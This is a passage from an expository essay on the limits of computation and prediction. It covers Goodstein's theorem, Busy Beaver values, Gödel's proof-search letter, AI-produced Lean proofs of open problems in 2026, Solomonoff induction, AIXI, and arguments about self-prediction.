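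The most famous example is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In the late 1930s Gödel described a universe of sets in which the ZFC axioms and the hypothesis both hold, which showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot disprove the hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed how to build a universe in which the axioms hold and the hypothesis fails, so ZFC cannot prove it either. Set theorists still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true, or whether it has a truth value at all.

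Peano arithmetic is weaker, and some of the statements it cannot settle are true. One is Goodstein's theorem, which is about sequences that start with a number written in base 2, exponents included. For example, 4 is 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which in base 3 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The sequence that starts from 4 takes a number of steps with more than 120 million digits to get there.

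Goodstein's proof replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity). Changing the base does not change the resulting ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so Goodstein's sequence must end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The proof needs the same principle that Gentzen used to prove the consistency of arithmetic, and if Peano arithmetic could prove the theorem, it could prove its own consistency.

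The Paris–Harrington theorem of 1977 slightly strengthens the finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which Peano arithmetic can prove. A simple case of Ramsey's theorem is that any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More generally, if we colour all the pairs from a large enough set, or all the triples, using a fixed number of colours, we can find a subset of any size we like whose pairs or triples all have the same colour. Paris and Leo Harrington took sets of whole numbers and also required the subset to have at least as many members as the value of its smallest number. The set {3, 8, 20} meets this condition because it has three members, but {5, 8, 20} would need at least five. The strengthened theorem is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

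ZFC easily proves both theorems, so mathematicians using ordinary methods never notice that they have gone beyond Peano arithmetic. Arithmetical statements that are independent of ZFC itself are harder to find. Logicians constructed most of the known ones specifically to be independent, starting with the statement that ZFC is consistent.

### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives a way to ask how soon independence appears. It concerns Turing machines that have n states, write only 0s and 1s, and start on a tape filled with 0s. Some of these machines run for ever and others stop. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping. The two-state machine that runs longest before stopping has states A and B, starts in state A, and follows these rules.

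| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, stop |

It stops after six steps, so BB(2) is 6. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record-holder in 1989. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no other five-state machine runs for longer and then stops. It removed duplicates from the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, leaving about 181 million, and showed that each of these either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the result.

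No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Such a program would let us solve the halting problem, because we could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps and conclude that it never stops if it is still running.

ZFC also cannot prove some particular values of BB(n). In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove runs forever. Stefan O'Rear, Johannes Riebel and Rohan Ridenour then reduced the number of states to 748, 745 and 643 respectively. The 643-state machine lists the consequences of ZFC's axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose ZFC is consistent and proves that BB(643) is some number k. The machine does not stop within k steps, and ZFC can verify this by following the run. ZFC would therefore prove that the machine never stops, and hence that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second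 theorem. So ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(643), or of BB(n) for any larger n.

Nobody knows where between 5 and 643 states ZFC stops being able to settle which machines halt, though Aaronson has guessed that 20 states might be enough. Problems that are hard in the ordinary way appear with far fewer states. In 2024 the same collaboration found a six-state machine that it named Antihydra. In effect, the machine starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If the numbers behave like coin tosses, this almost certainly never happens, but nobody at the time could prove it. The lack of a proof is no reason to think that the question is independent of ZFC, since a proof may exist but be hard to find.

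### Adding axioms

Set theorists have proposed many new axioms to settle questions that ZFC leaves open. Most of these axioms assert that some very large infinite set exists. Gödel suggested judging such axioms partly by how useful their consequences are. A computer can also add axioms, either by following a fixed rule or by proposing them and working out what follows, as people do.

Turing studied what adding axioms can achieve in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Such a sequence of systems starts with Peano arithmetic, and each new system adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. After infinitely many rounds, all the axioms are pooled into one system, and the process continues from there. Turing considered statements of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, with P applied to even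 numbers. He proved that for every true statement of this form, some such sequence proves it one step after the first pooling.

Pooling infinitely many systems requires a program that lists them. The program in Turing's proof lists them in the normal way as long as every number it has checked has property P. If it found a number without the property, it would add a system that includes the claim that the pooled system is consistent. The pooled system would then prove its own consistency and so, by the second theorem, would be inconsistent. The next system in the sequence assumes that the pooled system is consistent, so it can prove that every number has property P. But the program lists the intended systems only if that statement is true, so choosing the right program requires already knowing the answer.

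Solomon Feferman went further in 1962. In his sequences, each new system adds the stronger assumption that whatever the previous system proves of each number separately is true of all numbers. He showed that the systems along some path together prove every true statement of arithmetic. No program can follow such a path, because its output would be a sound and complete formal system for arithmetic, which the first theorem rules out. People could do better only if they had a reliable way to choose the path, which Lucas and Penrose would also need, and nobody has described one.

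### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Even when a statement can be proved, every attempt to find a proof can fail because there are so many possible proofs. Gödel raised this problem in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956. He imagined a machine that determines, for any formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") and any number n, whether the formula has a proof of length n. He asked how fast the running time of the best such machine must grow with n in the worst case.

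Gödel considered how many steps a machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. If that number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. This would be true even though Turing had proved that no program can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof of any length. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible.

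This is close to asking whether P equals NP. A program can check a proposed proof of n symbols quickly, so the problem of whether a statement has such a proof is in NP. If P equals NP, some program answers it in polynomial time, and we could then find the proof one symbol at a time. We would ask whether a proof begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then the second, and so on until the answer is yes. Then we would keep that symbol and move on to the next position. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a proof of 1,000 symbols, this takes at most 50,000 questions, although there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of that length. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes, because one could use it to solve the other six problems.

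Even if P equals NP, a fast method for finding proofs would only find those that are not too long. Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems with short proofs in one system have only enormously long proofs in a weaker one. If P and NP differ, no program can quickly find every short proof, but a program might still find many of the ones that mathematicians want.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's model found the results for roughly $2,000 of computation in total, and each came with a certificate in Lean, a language that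 lets a computer check every step of a proof.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, by the count in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Both are in Lean.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the model fully or partly solved 372 of them (9.3%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and 78 were counterexamples. Complete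 Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. In the summer, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that behave as the hypothesis requires (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On November 20 Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He had worked on it with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

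No person could check the proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean community checked it in a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

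The checkers had become a worry because AI models had got good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own correctness. That proof relies on the axioms of set theory. Some such outside assumption is unavoidable, since Lean's logic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

The invariant subspace problem, by contrast, ended in a short counterexample. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, similarly, every bounded operator on infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting for much of quantum physics, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself.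 In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer is yes, then withdrew it after a gap turned up within days, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).

Incompleteness has not stopped computers from solving open problems in mathematics. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The operator is a limit of operators built from ever larger finite-dimensional blocks. Claude had read a related construction in one of OpenAI's October results, which kept the blocks separate, and it coupled copies of each block instead. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three checkers,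 and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Why Gödel's and Turing's theorems still stand

A Lean certificate shows that a statement is provable in Lean's logic, which Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 to be about as strong as ZFC with some extra axioms about large infinite sets. The Riemann hypothesis was therefore never among the statements that incompleteness makes unprovable in that logic. A program that lists every proof in that logic would also have reached a proof of the hypothesis, given enough time. The same is true of everything mathematicians have proved from the usual axioms, so Gödel's theorem never gave any reason to expect that machines would prove less than people do.

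Turing's theorem rules out a program that correctly answers every question of certain kinds, so it is consistent with a model solving under 10% of the problems it attempts. The model's failures are not evidence of incompleteness either, because an unsuccessful search does not show whether the model missed a proof or no proof exists in ZFC.

### Predictions that failed

The record does contradict some informal expectations about how hard it would be to automate mathematics. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers and verifying them. He now says he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge released the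 proof about three months later.

AI systems have taken over a good part of the search for proofs without any discovery like P = NP, though Gödel's letter made it natural to think they would need one. This was possible because they had to find only some short proofs, while a worst-case limit applies to a method that must find every one. The results are also evidence against the view, which many readers took from Penrose, that research mathematics needs an insight no computer has.

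P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will settle it in his lifetime. A proof that P and NP differ must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size, and he sees no good approach to this. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also once looked hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Fortnow's argument concerns the methods available now, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems might do with new ones.

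## Can any method learn to predict every pattern?

No computer program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer program can generate. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 with a diagonal argument. A year later Ray Solomonoff published a method that does learn to predict every such sequence, but no program can carry it out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to turn inductive reasoning into a formal method. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). He showed that no method meets both conditions.

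Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one bit at a time, and a predictor forecasts each bit before it appears. A simple predictor is majority rule, which forecasts whichever bit has come up more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by working out each forecast and making the next bit the opposite.

| Step | Bits so far | Forecast | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
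| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

Majority rule is wrong every time on a sequence with a simple pattern. A second rule, which forecasts 0 first and then the opposite of the previous bit, makes only one mistake on this sequence. But the same construction, applied to the second rule, produces the sequence 1111…, on which the second rule is always wrong and majority rule makes only one mistake.

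The construction works on any predictor that a computer can run. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each forecast, so the sequence is computable. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program prints a bit that the predictor gave a probability of a half or less. Random forecasts do not help much either. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program can estimate how likely each forecast is and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than guessing.

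### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The first million binary digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Of the 2ⁿ strings with n bits, fewer than one in 1,000 have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. For an infinite sequence, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it without stopping.

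Complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. The constant can still matter. Sterkenburg notes that for any one string, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference in complexity as large as we like.

### Solomonoff's predictor

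Solomonoff's method considers every program at once and gives short programs more weight. A program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) For any string x, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

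M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose that only two programs have outputs beginning 101010, and that one is 5 bits long and keeps alternating forever, while the other is 8 bits long and prints only 0s after that point. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 1. If it is 1, the predictor rules out the longer program. The real calculation includes infinitely many programs but works the same way.

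If the shortest program that generates the sequence has K bits, this predictor makes at most K errors in the whole infinite sequence, where an error means giving the true next bit a probability of a half or less. The shortest program is never ruled out, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the bits that actually came next. Each error at least halves this product, so more than K errors would push M(x) below 2⁻ᴷ.

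*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound in its usual form. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the predictor gave to the true bit. The errors over the whole sequence add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the total is at most about 693, however long the sequence is. The proof in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* takes one line and uses the fact that 1 − a is never greater than −ln a.

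The source may also be random, like a biased coin, provided a program can compute its probabilities. Solomonoff proved an error bound for this case 14 years after his original proposal, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one. The expected total error is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of the source.

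### Why no program can run it

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute M. Suppose one could. We could then build a sequence as Putnam did, choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most a half. After t bits, M(x) would be at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the sequence would be computable, so M(x) could never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the sequence's complexity. These bounds contradict each other once t is greater than K.

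A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight to a total once it has printed x. In general nobody can tell how close the total is to M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print x. The estimate of a forecast is one such total divided by another, so it can rise and fall before it settles. Solomonoff's forecasts are therefore limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, even though there may be no way of knowing when a guess is close.

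### Does Solomonoff escape Putnam's argument?

Some of Solomonoff's supporters regard his method as a solution to the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferring the future from the past. Sterkenburg examines whether the method avoids Putnam's argument by relaxing the second condition. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's definition rigorous, replaced computable probabilities with semi-computable ones, which a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this wider class and gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member of the class gives it, which allows M to learn. No computable function can do the same for all computable probabilities.

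But the forecasts are ratios of M's values, and Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to show that these ratios are not semi-computable. Suppose a program could approximate them from below. We could then print 1s until the approximate forecast for another 1 rose above a half, print a 0 instead, and start again. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s for ever would be computable, and the predictor would learn it. This procedure would produce a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence.

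Allowing all limit-computable predictors does not help, because Putnam's original argument then works again with a program that can look up answers to the halting problem. In practice, anyone who wants to act on a forecast also has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction is possible.

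Supporters often reply that Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg thinks this advice has almost no content. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable programming language and time limit. Solomonoff's predictor was also admired because it can learn all computable sequences, and no computable approximation can do that.

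In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept that every computable predictor has a rival that beats it by forecasting the opposite. Adding the rival to a weighted mixture of predictors deals with that rival, but a new one then beats the mixture. They argue that a predictor needs to compete only with methods that people could find. They give Solomonoff's predictor access to everything its user already knows, which might include a copy of the World Wide Web. They then prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data, as it would if someone had written the answers into it.

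This is a good reply to the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary, since a user with a better language can make it available to the predictor. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about computability, because the theorem is still about a predictor that nobody can run, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and accuracy.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

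Gregory Chaitin used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a version of Gödel's first theorem, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes in its survey. For any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that F cannot prove a complexity greater than L for any particular string. Yet all but finitely many strings have a complexity greater than L, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer.

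To see why, suppose a 10,000-bit program searches through the proofs of F for a proof that some string has a complexity greater than 100,000. If it finds one, it prints the string and stops. F would then prove that no program of 100,000 bits or fewer can print the string, but it could also prove that this program does, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no such proof. The argument works for any large enough L because writing L into the program takes only about log₂ L bits.

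The proof resembles an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described in under twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in eleven words. F can prove that most strings of a million bits have a complexity greater than 100,000. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce such a string, but F cannot prove that the string's complexity is that high.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also mention a conjecture that a theory's theorems cannot be much more complex than the theory itself. The conjecture needs careful wording, because even a weak system can prove that x = x for strings x of any complexity.

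### Legg's theorems

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so Legg asked whether a simple predictor could at least learn all the simple ones. He defined learning a sequence as eventually making no more mistakes on it, and he allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

He proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against the predictor. A program for that sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions to reverse its forecasts, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The predictor never learns this sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be greater than n, and the predictor's can't be much less than n.

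Predictors of about this size do exist. Legg describes one that contains a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one bit more than the sequence so far. It then looks among these for a program whose output matches the sequence and forecasts that program's next bit. Once the sequence is long enough, the programs that eventually stop printing no longer interfere. Writing down h takes about n bits, so the predictor's complexity is not much more than n. However, h is hard to find because no program can compute it for every n.

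Legg's other main theorem is that, for any consistent formal system F that can express the relevant statements, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, F cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The proof follows Chaitin's. If F could prove this about some predictor, a program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. The program would need about log₂ n bits to write down n, plus a fixed number of bits. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of at least about n, so when n is large the program would be too short to print it. Legg estimated that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F and of the programming language.

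He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. His theorem supports this only for predictors meant to learn every sequence up to some high complexity. It does not rule out a proof that a predictor learns a narrower class of sequences, and a good record on real data can be strong evidence even without a proof.

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that, under several standard definitions of successful learning, no program can decide for every machine-learning model whether it can learn. For some models, a given formal system can neither prove nor disprove that they can learn. The proofs construct models whose success depends on whether a particular program halts or a particular formal system is consistent. As with Rice's theorem, other models may be easy to assess.

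### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that might be producing them, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops those that contradict what it has seen. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later. Rewards in the distant future usually count for less.

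Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no version of AIXI is computable. If one were, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of it and compares the agent's actions with the copy's. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the actions match, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first mismatch. AIXI's actions would always match the copy's, so it would receive no reward and learn to predict almost none.

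But this environment would be a program, and nothing AIXI observed would rule it out, so its weight would stay above some fixed positive number w. In this environment, a different action would bring a reward of 1 from then on, so AIXI would value that action at w or more. Once AIXI expected less than w from its usual action, it would have to choose differently, which contradicts the assumption that it never deviates.

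AIXI is in one respect harder to compute than Solomonoff's forecasts. Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of universal machine, Hutter's original definition with an infinite future is not even limit-computable. One reason is that AIXI has to break ties, and establishing that two actions have exactly the same value is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones. The other is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures where the environment never stops. Leike and Hutter let the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they count rewards even if the environment later stops. The revised agent is limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses at its next action that eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, but there is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled.

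Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI may also explore too little to correct a bad set of initial weights, as Leike and Hutter point out in their work on Solomonoff induction. It therefore does not always end up acting as well as possible.

Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, is computable. It considers only programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must also estimate its own future reward and have a proof that the estimate is never too high. Before each action, AIXItl runs all these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. It therefore performs at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. But choosing one action takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If l is only 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ times the limit for a single program. AIXItl also ignores good programs that never overestimate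 their reward but have no proof of this.

### What programs can still learn

The sequence that defeats a predictor is tailor-made for it. A slightly longer predictor, which runs the first one and reverses its forecasts, gets every bit of that sequence right. More generally, every computable sequence has a predictor that is not much longer than the shortest program for the sequence. Putnam's argument gives no reason to expect the weather, for example, to produce the one sequence that a particular forecaster gets wrong, although people who hear a forecast can react to it. (The no-free-lunch theorems are about something else, the average performance of a method when all possible patterns count equally.)

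A simple predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's example is a predictor that always forecasts 0. It learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated the beginning. A short program that looks for repetition can learn to continue any sequence that repeats the same block of bits, even if the block is a million random bits long.

Legg's lower bound depends on sequences that take an enormous time to generate. He proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. These include any sequence that a real computer could generate at length. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, finds the first one in a fixed order whose output matches those bits, and predicts that program's next bit. This method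 is too slow to use because after 100 bits it could need about 10⁶⁰ steps for a single forecast. For ordinary patterns, the obstacles are therefore computing time and the amount of data a predictor needs.

Practical predictors need much less computation. Data compression is one way to test them, because a predictor that gives high probabilities to the text that comes next can be used to store it in fewer bits. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any information, within limits on computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry combines the predictions of many neural networks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to treating such success as evidence that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method, since any good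 general predictor would exploit the statistical regularities in text. The objection is fair, because a network can predict text well without weighting programs by their length.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates what a predictor loses by only approximating Solomonoff's. It defines η as the extra prediction loss in bits, averaged over sources using Solomonoff's own weights. The extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most η ln 2. But for a single source of complexity K, the total error can be as large as a constant times K + η2ᴷ. If η is 0.001 and K is 30, the second term is more than a million. In the paper's worst case, the approximation is bad only after an opening string that is very rare overall but that one particular source always produces.

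Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why AI models can score well on benchmarks overall and still do badly on rare kinds of task. The theory also points to a partial remedy, which is to take a fixed share of the training data from a rare but important group of sources. The bound on the average error for that group then depends on that share rather than on how rare the group originally was.

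## Can a predictor forecast itself, or people who react to its forecasts?

In Putnam's argument, a predictor fails because each term of a sequence is the opposite of its forecast. A person or machine that learns of a forecast about itself can also do the opposite of what was forecast. From 1950 onwards, several philosophers used this possibility to argue that parts of the future are unpredictable even if the present fully determines them. Nobody can announce a correct yes-or-no forecast to someone who reliably does the opposite. But people often react less sharply, and a forecaster can then allow for the reaction and still be right.

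### Popper's calculating machine

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future states, even in a world without quantum chance. He was attacking Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that anyone who knew enough about the present could calculate the whole future. Laplace's imaginary calculator could be outside the world it predicted, but Popper considered a physical machine inside that world. Such a machine would need a description of its own present state, but taking in the description would change that state. It would also have to work out its own later steps, including those of this calculation, before taking them.

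A program can contain a copy of its own text, so the need for a self-description is not a serious obstacle for a computer. Time is a bigger problem. If a machine predicts itself by simulating itself, the simulated machine must also run a simulation, and so on, so the simulation never gets ahead of the machine. Reviewing Popper's later book on the subject, *The Open Universe*, in the *London Review of Books*, the biologist John Maynard Smith called it reasonable to claim that no calculator can predict its own future.

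The argument is about complete self-prediction, but partial self-prediction is possible. A program can print "I will stop within a second" and then stop, and a person who sets an alarm for seven can usually forecast when they will wake up.

### MacKay's forecast of a choice

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay asked what happens when people hear forecasts of their own choices. He imagined a scientist who knows everything about someone's brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description covers the person's breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast they breathe. The scientist can allow for this and find a description that will be correct once the person has read it.

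MacKay thought that if a person believed a description of their own brain, it would no longer be accurate for the part that takes in the description, because believing it changes that part. He held that the truth is something "anyone would be right to believe". Since this person would be wrong to believe the description, he denied that it was simply true. He accepted that it is valid for a scientist who keeps it secret from the person, and he did not think that brains break physical laws.

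MacKay was right about a description of the brain as it was before the reading, but a forecast of the choice itself is different. If a friend tells Anna that she will order coffee and she believes it, her brain changes, but she may order coffee anyway, and the friend may have taken that change into account. MacKay's argument still supports the more modest point that the forecast does not make the decision for Anna, who still has to choose and may choose tea.

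### Scriven's contrarian

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a contrarian who wants to prove the predictor wrong. Suppose tea is worth 5 to her, coffee is worth 3, and surprising the predictor is worth more than 2. She then does best to order whichever drink the predictor did not forecast.

Keeping the forecast secret does not help in Scriven's set-up. The contrarian has all the predictor's information and enough computing power to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will order tea, she knows the predictor will forecast tea, so she orders coffee. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must either contain an error or imply no forecast of her choice. He pointed out that a computer can easily be a contrarian too, so the argument is not specific to people. He also noted that a contrarian with n options can defy at most n −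 1 predictors, so with only tea and coffee, she cannot prove two predictors wrong if they disagree.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on human unpredictability* (1966, reprinted 1999) that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the contrarian can both have time to finish their calculations. But each has to reproduce the other's reasoning, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to calculate. For example, a predictor with time for two million steps may be able to forecast a contrarian with time for one million, because the contrarian runs out of time before she can work out the forecast. A contrarian with three million steps might escape this predictor but not one with four million. If each needs more steps than the other, they cannot both finish. Scriven's argument therefore does not show that there is a choice no predictor could forecast.

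This reply works only if the contrarian has to calculate the forecast. If the predictor must announce it an hour before she orders, she can listen and do the opposite, and extra computing power will not help the predictor. Even so, once the predictor has announced tea, everyone, including the predictor, knows that she will order coffee. The predictor cannot tell her this before she orders without making it false. Scriven therefore went too far in concluding that complete information about her would imply no forecast. If the world is deterministic, the information implies both the announcement and her choice, and an observer whose forecast never reaches her could derive both.

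### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert gave this kind of argument a mathematical form that does not depend on how the predictor works. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. He defines an inference device as anything with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion. For example, the setup might be a weather model, its data and the question "Will it rain at noon?", and the conclusion might be the answer on the screen.

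A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, the device has a setup that correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every possible history in which the device has that setup. For example, a device that infers whether it will rain needs one setup that correctly answers "Will it rain?" and another for "Will it stay dry?". The definition does not involve time, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

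Every device has something that it cannot infer. The simplest example is whether its own conclusion will be "no", since both "yes" and "no" would be false. Wolpert shows how to turn this into a question about the future of the universe. Take every state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the device's screen, and use the laws of physics to work out the state each would lead to the next day. In a deterministic universe, asking whether the next day's state will be outside this resulting set amounts to asking whether the screen will show "no" at noon. No way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer, even if the setup includes that answer. This limit does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the computer.

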